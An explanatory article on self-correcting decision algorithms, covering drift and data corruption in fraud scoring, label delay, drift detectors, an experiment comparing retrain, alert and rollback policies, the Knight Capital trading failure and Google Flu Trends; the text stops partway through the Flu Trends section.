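# Self-correcting decision algorithms and their recovery from shocks and errors

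## What a self-correcting decision system is

A self-correcting decision system is software that makes or recommends decisions about individual cases, compares those decisions with what happened afterwards, and changes its own rules or parameters to reduce its errors. Governments, hospitals and banks use algorithms to decide whom to test at a border, which patients need a doctor soon, or who gets a loan. Some of these algorithms revise themselves as results come in, while others change only when staff rebuild them. Designers hope that self-correcting systems will recover from mistakes and sudden changes without a rebuild.

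An adaptive system is a decision system whose rules or parameters change after deployment in response to new data. Self-correction is a narrower term for changes the system makes, by a built-in procedure, to reduce errors it has detected. A model that refits itself every night on faulty data is adaptive, even though each refit makes it worse.

A bank's card-fraud score is a familiar example. When a customer taps a card, the software uses the amount, shop, country and hour to compute a score, the probability that the purchase is fraudulent. The bank declines the purchase if the score is above some threshold. Engineers call the true outcome the label, and the bank learns it later, when the cardholder disputes the charge on the monthly statement or lets it stand. The bank compares labels with scores and counts the frauds it let through and the honest purchases it blocked. The software then moves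 the threshold or retrains the model, which means fitting it again on newer data. A spam filter runs the same loop faster, because a user who presses the "report spam" button supplies a label within hours.

### O'Reilly's four conditions and Morozov's objection

Tim O'Reilly, the founder of the technology publisher O'Reilly Media, proposed that governments regulate this way. In *Open Data and Algorithmic Regulation* (2013), a chapter of the collection *Beyond Transparency*, he took spam filters, fraud monitoring and aircraft autopilots as his models and named four things they have in common:

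1. The people in charge understand in depth what outcome they want.
2. They measure in real time whether they are getting it.
3. Algorithms, meaning sets of rules, make adjustments as new data arrive.
4. From time to time someone examines more deeply whether the algorithms themselves are correct and work as expected.

The first three conditions are long established in engineering. *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation* (Cristianini and Scantamburlo, 2019) identifies them as the central requirements of any feedback-control system, and a household thermostat meets them. But if the thermostat's thermometer reads three degrees low, the thermostat will keep the room three degrees too warm while its readings match the target exactly. Nothing inside the loop can reveal the fault, because the loop's only measure of the temperature is the faulty thermometer. The fourth condition is therefore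 a check from outside the loop, such as a person measuring the room with a second thermometer.

It is also the easiest one to leave out. Cristianini and Scantamburlo omit it from their summary of O'Reilly's proposal, and O'Reilly himself omits it when he explains why people accept central banks, his best example from government. His account of Google comes closer to including it. In the inner loop, Google counts a "short click" when users click a search result and come straight back, and enough short clicks push the result down the page. Google also gives searches to tens of thousands of people, asks whether they found what they were looking for, and changes the algorithms if enough of them say no. In Beyond Transparency, O'Reilly asks governments to build similar quality measurements, which test a system against its original goal as well as its existing rules, and to keep the underlying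 data open to audit.

In *Algorithmic Regulation*, the legal scholar Karen Yeung defines the term more loosely in one respect: the system may refine its operations automatically or merely prompt someone else to refine them. Her definition therefore includes many systems that do not themselves learn. It is stricter in requiring that the refinement always serve "a pre-specified goal", which someone chose before the system began operating.

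In *The Meme Hustler* (2013), the critic Evgeny Morozov attacks O'Reilly mainly over this choice. The essay responds to O'Reilly's talks, not to the four-point list. Morozov argues that choosing the outcome is a political act and that O'Reilly treats it as a technical one. The scheme suits central banks, which have clear numerical targets and a few levers, but legislatures work differently. Morozov quotes O'Reilly recalling a conversation about online piracy bills with Nancy Pelosi, the congressional leader. She said that Congress had to satisfy both the technology industry and the film industry. O'Reilly thought that it had to "get the right answer", as Google does when it demotes low-quality sites. Morozov replies that Google owes nothing to the sites in its index, whereas Congress has to hear the parties to a dispute. Under O'Reilly's model, he writes, citizens may find bugs in the system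 but may not "ask whether the system's goals are right to begin with".

The objection applies to the first condition, not to the mechanics of feedback, and it is hard to answer because the arithmetic depends on the choice of goal. According to an essay in Cato Unbound on software that scores families for the risk of child abuse, nobody can train the algorithm without deciding how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed case. If the number is twenty, the agency should investigate whenever the probability of abuse, *p*, satisfies *p* > (1 − *p*)/20, which means any *p* above 1/21, or about 4.8%. More data will improve the estimate of *p* but can't show whether twenty was the right number, since that depends on how bad a wrongful investigation is compared with a missed case of abuse.

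In *The great question of the 21st century*, O'Reilly later offered four tests for trusting an algorithm whose workings are secret. The third, as listed in Boing Boing's *Rules for trusting "black boxes" in algorithmic control systems* (2016), is whether the creators' goals match those of the people who use it. This test is useful for a search engine but less so for a fraud investigation, where the person being investigated is not a customer and may well want something different from what the taxpayer wants.

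### Drift, input shift and data corruption

Even when the goal is settled, the conditions under which a model learned may change. A shock is a sudden change in the world or the data, of a kind absent from what the designers built the system on. Statisticians describe the effects of a shock with two expressions. P(X) is how often each kind of input occurs. P(Y|X) is the chance of the outcome Y given the inputs X, such as the chance that a purchase is fraudulent given that it comes from abroad.

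In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) define three kinds of change. Drift is a change in P(Y|X), the relation the model should learn. Input shift, which they call virtual or covariate drift, is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. Data corruption is an upstream fault that alters the recorded inputs. It changes the observed P(X) but not the relation the model should learn, so "adapting to it is an error rather than ...".

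All three can affect the fraud score. Suppose one purchase in ten comes from abroad, and 2% of foreign purchases and 0.2% of domestic ones are fraudulent, so the overall fraud rate is 0.38%. An input shift would occur if holiday travel raised the foreign share to 30%. Drift would occur if a criminal gang started using stolen cards abroad and fraud among foreign purchases rose to 5.6%. Data corruption would occur if a software fault labelled a batch of domestic purchases as foreign, raising the recorded foreign share to 30% even though nobody's behaviour had changed.

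| Situation | Recorded foreign share | Fraud among purchases recorded as foreign | Overall fraud rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10% | 2.0% | 0.38% |
| Input shift | 30% | 2.0% | 0.74% |
| Drift | 10% | 5.6% | 0.74% |
| Data corruption | 30% | 0.8% | 0.38% |

Input shift and drift produce the same jump in total fraud but call for different responses. Under input shift, the old scores are still right, unless the model had seen too few foreign purchases to score them well. Under drift, the scores are wrong and the model needs retraining. Under corruption, the share of foreign purchases looks exactly as it does in the holidays. If the bank retrains on the corrupted records, the model will learn to assign foreign purchases a 0.8% risk, and once someone fixes the feed, it will rate real foreign purchases at well under half their true risk. Sadeghian and colleagues note that a detector that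 monitors only the error rate may be unable to tell corruption from real drift.

### The cost of waiting for labels

The last two columns of the table depend on labels, which often arrive late. Label delay is the time between a decision and the arrival of its label. A cardholder may take a month to notice a strange charge, and a lender may wait a year or more to learn whether a borrower will repay.

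Take a system that makes 1,000 decisions a day and gets 5% of them wrong. One morning conditions change and the error rate goes to 15%. The system now makes 150 errors a day where it used to make 50, which is 100 extra. If labels take 30 days, 3,000 extra errors occur before any accuracy check can see the first of them. In general the hidden damage is

extra errors = decisions per day × rise in error rate × delay in days.

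Throughout that month the accuracy report still shows 5%, because every label that arrives is for a decision made before the change. An operator who checked the report daily would see no sign of a problem.

Almost all of the loss here comes from the wait for labels. When the first day's labels arrive, the operator sees about 150 errors instead of the expected 50, and the standard deviation of that daily count from chance alone is only about 7. A smaller change would take longer to notice. If the error rate had gone from 5% to 6%, the operator would need about five days of new labels to be reasonably sure. If retraining requires ten full days of labelled cases from after the original change, the new model cannot be ready before day 40, and the extra errors come to 4,000.

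Sadeghian and colleagues separate measures that need labels from those that need only the inputs. Measures that need labels, such as accuracy, lag by the length of the label delay, while the others run live. An input check can therefore catch a broken feed on the day it breaks, a month before the accuracy figures change. In the table's examples, however, it would raise the same alarm for the holiday season as for the software fault, and no alarm for pure drift, where the foreign share stays at 10%. Drift with slow labels is the worst combination, because the input check misses it and the accuracy figures arrive late. A bank can shorten the wait by phoning a random sample of customers each day to ask whether a purchase was theirs, if it will pay for the calls.

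Some labels never arrive because the system's own decisions prevent them. This is a feedback loop, in which the system's decisions shape the data it later learns from. A declined purchase cannot turn into a disputed charge, so the bank does not find out whether it was legitimate. If the model wrongly rates one country's purchases as dangerous and the bank declines them all, the bank gets no data that could correct the model, and the error can persist through any number of retrainings or grow with each one. The usual remedy is exploration, which means using some decisions to learn about uncertain cases. Here the bank would approve a small random share of the purchases it would normally decline, and accept some fraud in exchange for the information. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act describes feedback loops as the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations".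 It requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn while in use to eliminate that risk or reduce it as far as possible.

### Resilience in official texts

Many organisations start from the definition of recovery in the AI Risk Management Framework, which the American standards agency NIST is now revising. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the framework, defines a resilient system as one that can withstand unexpected adverse events or changes in its environment, or can keep functioning through change and "degrade safely and gracefully when this is necessary". It also defines resilience more briefly as "the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event". NIST distinguishes this from robustness, the ability to maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances, and from reliability, which is performance without failure for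 a given time under given conditions. Roughly, a robust fraud score hardly gets worse in the holidays, while a resilient one may get worse but does so safely and then recovers.

Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" regarding errors, faults and inconsistencies. It lists backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, whereas NIST would class them under resilience. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) interprets both robustness and cybersecurity in the Act as requiring resilience against performance disruptions. Neither the Act nor the NIST text specifies how far performance may fall or how fast it must recover. NIST leaves the metrics and thresholds to human judgement.

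In practice, graceful degradation usually means falling back on a simpler rule, controller or human procedure when operators do not trust the adaptive part. The bank might send every purchase above $500 to a clerk. That would catch less fraud than a working model, and it only helps if the amount field is still correct. Rollback, a return to an earlier version of the model or software, undoes a bad retraining. It does not fix drift, because the earlier version was trained on even older data. A canary test makes rollback less disruptive by trying a new version on a small share of cases, say 2% of purchases, before it replaces the old one, though comparing the accuracy of the two versions still has to wait for labels. Choosing between retraining, alerting a person and rolling back is itself a decision problem.

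### Three things called correction

All of these tools act on the model. People harmed by a wrong decision usually mean something else by "correction", and the word covers three different acts.

The first is fixing the model so that it makes fewer errors. Engineers use the term "self-correction" only for this. It relies on totals across many cases, so the bank can learn from its labels that it blocks too many honest foreign purchases, and lower the scores, without contacting any of the customers it blocked.

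The second is reversing a decision. A traveller whose card is declined at a hotel desk needs the bank to approve that payment that night, and a better model next month won't help her. To get the decision reversed, she must know that it went against her and be able to reach someone with the authority to overrule the score. NIST similarly writes that risk management may need human intervention where a system "cannot detect or correct errors", and that redress often depends on transparency.

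The third is compensating the person harmed. If the traveller slept in the station and missed a flight, approving her card in the morning does not make up for it. Someone has to work out what she lost because of the wrong decision and pay her for it, which requires records of past decisions and, usually, an institution that admits fault.

In the example with late labels, a perfect repair on day 40 would return the error rate to 5% but would not correct the 4,000 extra wrong decisions already made. Reversing them or compensating for them would mean handling each one individually. These types of correction can also help one another. A successful complaint helps the customer and also provides a label, often an early one, which improves the model if the bank records it. If the complaints desk and the modelling team keep separate files, the model can keep making the same mistake even though a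 clerk reverses it every week.

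## An experiment on when to retrain, alert or roll back

The fraud-score example showed that a holiday season and a software fault can set off the same alarm. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) describes an engineer at a shopping site who faces this problem when page visits by younger users suddenly drop. The right response may be to wait, retrain the model or repair the data feed, and the engineer can't tell which from the alert alone.

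Sadeghian and colleagues ran an experiment on when to retrain, alert or roll back. Their framework, RAR, sets explicit conditions for each response and assigns each a penalty. They predicted that RAR would never do meaningfully worse than simpler policies, and that it would do much better when labels were scarce, retraining carried a high penalty or inputs were corrupt. The prediction did not hold as stated.

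### How a drift detector works

Most drift detectors monitor the model's errors, and every detector trades faster detection against fewer false alarms. Suppose a bank checks 100 labelled purchases a day and its fraud score normally gets 5 of them wrong, but then the error rate doubles to 10%. If the bank sounds an alarm on any day with 9 or more errors, it will catch the doubling in about a day and a half on average, but it will also get a false alarm every 16 days on average when nothing is wrong. If it waits for 12 errors, false alarms drop to one every 234 days, but the average time to catch the doubling rises to 3.4 days.

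The Drift Detection Method, which João Gama and colleagues published in 2004, uses a running average instead of daily counts. It tracks the error rate *p* over all *n* labelled cases so far and its standard deviation *s* = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and it stores the values from the moment when *p* + *s* was lowest. It signals drift when

*p* + *s* ≥ *p*min + 3*s*min.

After 1,000 purchases at a 5% error rate, *s* is 0.69 percentage points and the alarm line is at about 7.1%. If the error rate then doubles, the sum takes about 400 more purchases to cross the line. The detector is slower after a longer good record, because the old cases still count in the running average. After 10,000 purchases at 5%, it takes about 960 more.

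Cumulative-sum tests, which go back to the statistician E. S. Page in 1954, avoid the problem by throwing away good news. Each day the bank adds that day's errors to a running total and subtracts an allowance a little above normal, say 7. If the total falls below zero, the bank resets it to zero. Here is a run in which the error rate doubles after day 6:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
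|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 5 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 9 | 11 | 8 | 11 |
| Running total | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 11 |

With an alarm line at 10, the test raises an alarm on day 10. The daily rule with a limit of 12 would not have raised one by then, and the rule with a limit of 9 would have raised a false alarm on day 5. Lowering the alarm line to 5 would move detection up to day 8 but cause more false alarms over a long run. The Page–Hinkley test, one of the detectors RAR can use, is a variant that compares each value with the running average.

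Tuning these limits is harder than the example suggests. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, set an alarm at a 27% error rate for a model whose error rate was normally 23.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. A limit that raised few or no alarms on one randomly generated stream could raise many on another. He also tested ADWIN, a detector that keeps a window of recent errors and looks for a point where the older and newer parts differ by more than chance allows. At one sensitivity setting it gave no false alarms during calibration, but at half that setting it sometimes missed a sudden change. In 51 of 54 trial configurations on a set of 590,000 card transactions, of which 3.5% were fraudulent, ADWIN used up its retraining budget on false alarms before the change.

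### Three gates before retraining

The standard policy in the research literature retrains whenever the detector fires. RAR retrains only when three conditions, or gates, hold together.

The drift gate opens when a detector has raised a flag. The detector also estimates when the change began.

The label gate opens when enough cases from after the change have labels. RAR trains only on cases from after the estimated onset, in a window of up to 2,700, and requires labels for 70% of that window. In the experiment, labels arrive 800 cases late, so RAR can't retrain until 800 + 0.7 × 2,700 = 2,690 cases after the onset. The fixed 70% rule is crude, and could be replaced by CALIPER, a method from *When to Retrain after Drift* (2026) that estimates from the data how many cases a refit needs. On four datasets, CALIPER matched or beat the best of three fixed sizes.

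The degradation gate opens when the current model has lost at least five points of accuracy. RAR compares the 500 newest labelled cases with 1,000 cases from before the change. It skips the 200 cases just before the estimated onset, because detectors react late and some of those cases may come from after the change.

If the detector has fired but another gate's condition is not met, RAR issues an alert. It logs the event for a human operator, keeps the old model in service and uses a tighter limit to watch for further trouble. It also issues an alert without a detector flag if accuracy falls slightly or the inputs look unusual. If the missing labels then arrive while the flag is still active, RAR tests the gates again and may retrain.

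### The canary test, rollbacks and holds

A retrained model must first pass a two-stage canary test. In the first stage, RAR gives one case in five to the new model until 300 of those cases have labels. The old model scores the same cases in the background so that the two can be compared directly. In the second stage, the new model takes every case until another 600 cases have labels, and the old model continues to score them in the background.

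To decide on promotion, RAR looks only at the cases where exactly one model was right. If the new model alone was right on *a* cases and the old model alone on *b*, the new one needs

*z* = (*a* − *b*)/√(*a* + *b*) ≥ 1.

RAR switches to the new model at 40 against 30, where *z* is about 1.2, but keeps the old one at 35 against 30, where *z* is about 0.6. The threshold is low by scientific standards, since a new model no better than the old one would pass it about 16% of the time.

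RAR can abandon the new model at either stage, and the cause of the rollback determines what happens next.

| Cause | Trigger | Hold on retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than the old model | Accuracy below the old model's by more than a set margin | Soft, 1,500 cases |
| No skill | Accuracy below that of always guessing the commonest outcome | Soft, 1,500 cases |
| Corrupt inputs | Input checks fail repeatedly, e.g. a field freezes or its average moves by three standard deviations | Hard, up to 5,000 cases |

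During a soft hold, RAR may retrain early if accuracy collapses, labels are available and the inputs look clean. During a hard hold, RAR cannot retrain at all, because any new model would learn from bad data. But the hard hold ends early once 200 consecutive cases pass the input checks. Those checks need no labels, so RAR can confirm that a feed has recovered while the accuracy figures are still 800 cases behind.

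If labels stop arriving during the canary test, RAR times out and rolls back. After a real reversal in the world, a correct new model disagrees with the stale one on nearly every case, so disagreement between the two models is not a reliable substitute for labels. RAR treats disagreement as a fault only when the new model gives the same answer to every case and the old one does not.

The wait before retraining is at least 2,690 cases. The first canary stage needs 1,500 cases to produce 300 for the new model, plus 800 for their labels to arrive, and the second needs 600 plus 800. The full cycle therefore takes at least 6,390 cases, and RAR can finish it only if conditions stay stable for that long. The 800-case label delay is also short compared with the 30,000-case delay in the earlier example, where a system makes 1,000 decisions a day and gets labels 30 days late. By the framework's formulas,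 that system would need a training window of at least 100,000 cases, and a full cycle would last more than five months. RAR would be useful there only if the operator could get some labels faster.

### Net utility and the cost ratio ρ

Sadeghian and colleagues score each policy by its net utility, the number of correct predictions minus the cost of everything the policy did:

*U* = correct predictions − *C*r*N*r − *C*a*N*a − *C*b*N*b.

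The *N*s count retrainings, alerts and rollbacks, and the *C*s are their prices. An alert costs 5% as much as a retraining and a rollback 20%. The cost ratio ρ is the price of one retraining divided by the price of one wrong prediction. Since the formula sets the price of an error at 1, it becomes

*U* = correct predictions − ρ(*N*r + 0.05*N*a + 0.2*N*b).

Suppose that over 100,000 cases a policy of frequent retraining gets 82,000 right with 40 retrainings, while a cautious policy gets 80,000 right with 5 retrainings, 20 alerts and 3 rollbacks. The cautious policy's actions carry the same total penalty as 6.6 retrainings. Frequent retraining scores higher at ρ = 1 (81,960 to 79,993) and lower at ρ = 100 (78,000 to 79,340). The two policies score the same at a ρ of about 60.

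So ρ = 1 means that retraining a model costs the same as one error. That may be realistic for some automated advertising systems, but not for an organisation whose staff must validate each new version. If each retraining costs a bank $2,000 and an average error costs $10, ρ is 200.

### The design

The experiment used 13 data streams. Eight were real public datasets, including electricity prices, flight delays, forest cover, weather and three sets of insect-sensor readings. The researchers made the other five by injecting a disturbance into real data at a known point: a sudden change, a gradual change, a recurring change, corrupt inputs, or a period of corrupt inputs followed by a sudden change. A stream of poker hands, which had almost no drift, served as a control on which RAR should do nothing.

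RAR faced six baselines:

- never respond;
- retrain on a schedule, every 2,700 cases;
- retrain whenever ADWIN fires, and deploy at once;
- do the same, but with the two-stage canary test;
- only issue alerts;
- retrain on an ADWIN flag only if the expected gain covers the cost.

The last policy is the only one of the seven that takes ρ into account. It multiplies the estimated accuracy loss by the expected number of cases before the next flag. A loss of five percentage points over 2,700 cases means 135 avoidable errors, so the policy retrains if ρ is 135 or less.

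Every policy used the same kind of model, a decision tree that grows as cases arrive. Policies with a canary test ran 30 times on each stream, each time with a different random selection of cases going to the new model. The team wrote down its hypotheses before the main runs, but acknowledges that outsiders can't check the order because the plan was not under version control. The team also reports each failed hypothesis under the verdict rule it had set for it.

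### What the experiment found

At ρ = 1, RAR did not clearly outperform all its serious rivals on any of the 13 streams. On every stream, either scheduled or detector-triggered retraining had the highest average score or tied for it. Among six policies, scheduled retraining had an average rank of 1.8 and RAR 3.7, a difference too small to be statistically significant with 13 streams.

RAR did better when retraining was expensive. On four streams there was a range of ρ in which it beat scheduled retraining, detector-triggered retraining and doing nothing, all at once:

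| Stream | RAR beats all three when ρ is between |
|---|---|
| Electricity prices, injected corruption then sudden drift | 41 and 1,013 |
| Forest cover, unaltered | 146 and 1,706 |
| Forest cover, injected gradual drift | 162 and 1,984 |
| Electricity prices, injected sudden drift | 237 and 961 |

Below each range, retraining is so cheap that RAR loses accuracy by holding back, and above it, retraining is so expensive that the best policy is to leave the model alone. Four other streams had no such range, and on the remaining five, whether one existed depended on how cases were randomly routed. All four successes come from two underlying datasets, so they are weaker evidence than four independent successes would be. The researchers had planned to report values of ρ between 0.1 and 5, and they concede that this grid was misplaced. Nobody has measured whether real organisations fall inside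 the ranges. The hypothetical bank with ρ = 200 would fall inside three of the four.

RAR did less well against the cost-aware policy. At ρ of 10 or less, the cost-aware policy clearly beat RAR on 10 of 13 streams. At ρ = 100, RAR was ahead on five.

The length of the cycle seems to explain part of the pattern. On the insect stream whose documented changes came at least 25,497 cases apart, RAR had time to finish its cycle and beat detector-triggered retraining by 2,769 correct predictions at ρ = 1, net of costs. On the weather stream whose injected drift reversed every 2,253 cases, RAR did worse than doing nothing in 25 of 30 runs. But only seven streams allowed a test of this explanation, and one favourable result reversed when the researchers replaced the tree with another learning method.

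RAR did make fewer unnecessary retrainings. On the electricity stream with a sudden injected change, it retrained twice per run before the change, compared with 17 times for detector-triggered retraining. For an organisation that has to document and approve every new version, this difference may matter more than the utility score. Some of those early retrainings may have been justified, though, because the underlying real data also drifted.

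#### Removing the canary test

In a follow-up, the researchers switched off RAR's canary test and changed nothing else. At ρ = 1 this raised net utility on 11 of the 13 streams, lowered it on one and left the poker control unchanged. On the forest-cover stream, RAR without the test retrained 99 times per run instead of 61 and gained more than 14,000 points.

This result is awkward because software companies treat the technique as standard practice. The most likely explanation is that the test rejected too many good models. With 600 labelled cases, it can reliably detect accuracy differences of about two to three points, but detecting a one-point improvement takes about 1,700 to 6,800. Over 50,000 cases, a model with a one-point advantage makes 500 more correct predictions, while a wasted retraining at ρ = 1 counts as the loss of one. At high ρ, the test can improve results instead, because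 the version without it retrains much more often.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the canary test, because RAR can roll back only from within one, so removing the test also removed rollback. The team had planned to score each new model against its predecessor on the same 5,000 later cases, which would have shown directly how many bad models the test stopped. They cancelled that part after finding that some models appeared too near the end of a stream. The results therefore count against this canary test as part of this policy and with this overhead, but they don't show how well it catches bad models.

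#### Rollback on corrupt data

Corruption was supposed to be RAR's best case. The researchers altered the units of some flight-delay inputs and deleted some values, subtly enough that the input checks caught only 0.5% of the affected cases, so detecting the rest depended on the canary test. Rollbacks for poor quality fired after the corruption began in 22 of 30 runs. On a stream of about 539,000 cases, RAR still finished 25,819 points behind detector-triggered retraining and 23,361 behind scheduled retraining, and beat only the policies that never retrain.

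Sadeghian and colleagues attribute the loss to the label gate and the tree. The gate guarantees that RAR trains only on cases from after the change, but leaves it with up to 30% fewer labelled cases than its rivals. Under corruption, the true relation between inputs and outcome has not changed, so this guarantee does not help. The tree needs a lot of data because it splits on flight numbers, of which there are 6,585.

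The stream's design probably mattered as well. The corruption lasts from its onset to the end of the data, so a model refitted to corrupt inputs never receives clean ones afterwards, when the damage from the refit would appear. On the stream with temporary corruption, RAR beat detector-triggered retraining by only 207 points and lost to scheduled retraining by 387.

The stream meant to test the two kinds of hold gave a null result, because neither RAR nor a version with a single fixed hold was locked when the real drift arrived. The researchers then built another stream on which the timing would matter. The fixed hold blocked retraining through the drift in all 30 runs, while RAR's hard hold ended 146 cases before the drift. RAR's accuracy was 67%, compared with 62% for the fixed-hold version. The researchers call this an existence proof. Both versions would have been locked if the drift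 had come 200 cases earlier.

#### Does the schedule win elsewhere?

Dasari's study of 3,933 simulated runs also favors scheduled retraining. He limited each policy to a fixed number of retrainings and added a delay before each retrained model went live. When the model stayed frozen between retrainings, retraining on a fixed schedule beat retraining triggered by an error limit or by ADWIN under both sudden and gradual drift, by about 9 to 16 percentage points of accuracy on artificial data. The error-limit policy used up most of its retrainings on noise before the change, and ADWIN did not detect gradual drift. The triggered policies did better only when old conditions kept returning.

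When the model also adjusted itself slightly after every case, the choice of policy made no practical difference in any of 54 comparisons. This result depends on using a simple linear model and receiving labels immediately. A card-fraud system that receives its labels a month late could not adjust itself right after each case.

### When one error is much worse than another

Net utility gives every correct prediction one point, regardless of what it predicts. For example, if 38 of 10,000 card purchases are fraudulent, a model X that approves everything makes 38 errors. A model Y that catches 30 of the frauds, misses 8 and blocks 60 honest purchases makes 68 errors, so X scores 30 points higher on net utility. But if a missed fraud is as bad as twenty blocked honest purchases, X does 760 units of harm and Y does 220.

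RAR's decision rules have the same problem, because they also count errors. Suppose X is in service and Y is the retrained challenger. Of the 90 purchases where exactly one of them is right, X is right on 60 and Y on 30, so Y would fail the promotion test. Y would also tend to fail the check for models with no skill, because always guessing "honest" is more accurate than Y. A 600-case canary stage would contain two or three frauds on average, far too few to compare the models on the errors that matter most. A bank could weight the errors in these rules, and Sadeghian and colleagues say that their software allows this. However, they ran only the unweighted case and warn that weighting may change the ranking of policies.

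This matters for interpreting the canary test result. Most organisations use a canary test to keep a disastrous version away from most customers, but a disaster hardly changes an average over half a million equally weighted predictions. The researchers also measured the worst drop in accuracy over any 500 cases, and adding a canary test to detector-triggered retraining made that drop smaller on only 6 of 13 streams. But this is still a measure of accuracy, and a model that began to approve every fraud would barely change it. Where a single error can kill someone or ruin a family, it would be a mistake to drop the canary test because of these figures. It might be better to run the new model on all cases first without letting it decide any.

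Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, handle danger as a limit instead of a price. Their controller asks for labels on a random sample of recent cases and computes an upper bound on the current error rate:

upper bound = error rate in the sample + margin for sampling error.

While the bound stays below a chosen ceiling, the controller makes only adjustments that use few resources. When the bound exceeds the ceiling, the system stops deciding alone and hands cases to a person, and the controller moves on to rollback or retraining. With 12 errors in a sample of 200, a standard 95% upper bound on the error rate (Hoeffding's inequality) is about 14.7%, so a system with a 10% ceiling would hand cases over even though the observed rate is 6%. With 120 errors in 2,000, the bound is about 8.7% and the system may continue. The controller needs a wider margin than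 in these examples because it must hold at every check, not just one.

Under this rule the system may not run unsupervised above the ceiling, however much retraining cost that would save. Lamaakal and colleagues report almost no violations, at moderate cost, on medical images, a general image collection and artificial data. But the ceiling still applies to an average, and for classification they too count every error as 1. Their method accepts weighted errors, so a bank could score a missed fraud as 1 and a blocked purchase as 0.05. The method also needs sample labels quickly, and a lender that waits a year for repayments cannot supply them.

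Another option is recalibration, a smaller repair that keeps a model's ranking of cases and corrects only its predicted probabilities. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) tests this option and counts its cost as a fifth of retraining's. On 1.35 million loans from 2007 to 2018, a policy that recalibrated after moderate shifts and retrained after severe ones cut retraining-related cost by about 73% compared with retraining every year, but ranked borrowers slightly less well. Rahman and Tabassum chose the thresholds using data from all the years, so a lender setting them in advance would probably save less.

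### Knight Capital's rollback

Rollback is the cautious choice in all of these methods, on the assumption that the old version is safe. It may not be, as happened at Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, on 1 August 2012. Knight's order-routing software did not learn from data, so this was an ordinary software failure, not a failure of self-correction. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, described the failure in an order of October 2013.

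Knight had written new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start that morning. The code reused a flag, a marker attached to incoming orders, that had once switched on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left in the software. In the days before the launch, staff installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one and no second technician checked the work.

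When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market without tracking that the flagged orders had already been filled. Knight's engineers could see something was badly wrong but did not know the cause. In one attempt to stop it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The incoming orders still carried the flag, so Power Peg started on those servers too.

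In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares. Knight lost over $460 million. Releasing the code in stages had not protected the firm, because the fault was in the server that the release had missed and appeared only when flagged orders began to arrive. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg and an error, but Knight had not designed those messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. According to the SEC, the firm also had no procedures to guide its staff through a serious incident, so they had to diagnose the fault while the router went on trading.

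## Google Flu Trends and the model built to correct it

Google had a far better signal for its flu estimates than Knight Capital, whose useful warnings were in emails that nobody had arranged to read. Every week of the flu season, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, published the number that Google Flu Trends was estimating, but Google did not use it between rebuilds of the service.

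Google Flu Trends ran from November 2008 to August 2015. The weights of its American model changed only when Google's engineers revised it, in 2009, 2013 and 2014. The system produced estimates that health officials could use to plan, not decisions about individual cases. Researchers at Harvard then built ARGO, which refits itself every week against the CDC's figure.

### How Google turned searches into flu estimates

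About 3,000 American healthcare providers tell the CDC each week how many patients they saw and how many had a flu-like illness, meaning a fever above 100°F with a cough or sore throat. The CDC publishes the percentage of patients with such an illness on the Friday six days after the week ends, and revises it as late reports come in (Kandula and Shaman, 2019, *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*). Google hoped to supply the figure sooner.

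Its engineers counted the 50 million most common search queries in the United States week by week. They looked for queries whose past ups and downs matched the CDC's figures, and kept about 45. Each week the model took *Q*, the share of all searches that used one of these queries, and converted it into *P*, the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, describe the conversion as a linear model on the log-odds scale, which can be written

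ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *a* + *b* ln(*Q*/(1 − *Q*)).

The log-odds keep the estimate between 0 and 100%. The engineers fitted *a* and *b* to past seasons. In a test on data from 2007–08, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's. Because *a* and *b* are fixed, though, the formula works only as long as a given amount of illness produces the same share of searches.

### Why it missed the 2009 pandemic

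A new flu strain, H1N1 or "swine flu", reached the United States in spring 2009. From late March to early August, the correlation between Google's estimates and the CDC's figures was 0.29, compared with 0.91 before the pandemic. During the second wave, in the autumn, the estimates rose and fell at the right times but were much too low. The typical error was 2.3 percentage points, up from 0.6.

Cook and colleagues, who worked at Google and the CDC, found that 48% of the model's search volume concerned complications of flu, such as bronchitis and pneumonia. The relation between searches and illness changed during the pandemic, an example of drift. People searched for these complications less than the number of doctor visits would have predicted. The virus had also arrived in spring, and sick people may search differently in warm weather.

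On 24 September 2009 Google launched a new model, fitted partly to the first months of the pandemic. It used about 160 queries, and searches about flu symptoms made up 69% of the volume, up from 8%. Its typical error in the second wave was 0.7 points. Cook and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.95 for the first wave, but the engineers had fitted the model to those weeks, so this figure doesn't show how well it predicts.

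### Too high in 100 of 108 weeks

The new model later failed in the opposite direction, with estimates that were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013. At one point in the 2012–13 season, they were more than double the CDC's figure. Cook and colleagues wrote in 2011 that Google updated its models every year, but the American model barely changed from 2009 until the autumn of 2013.

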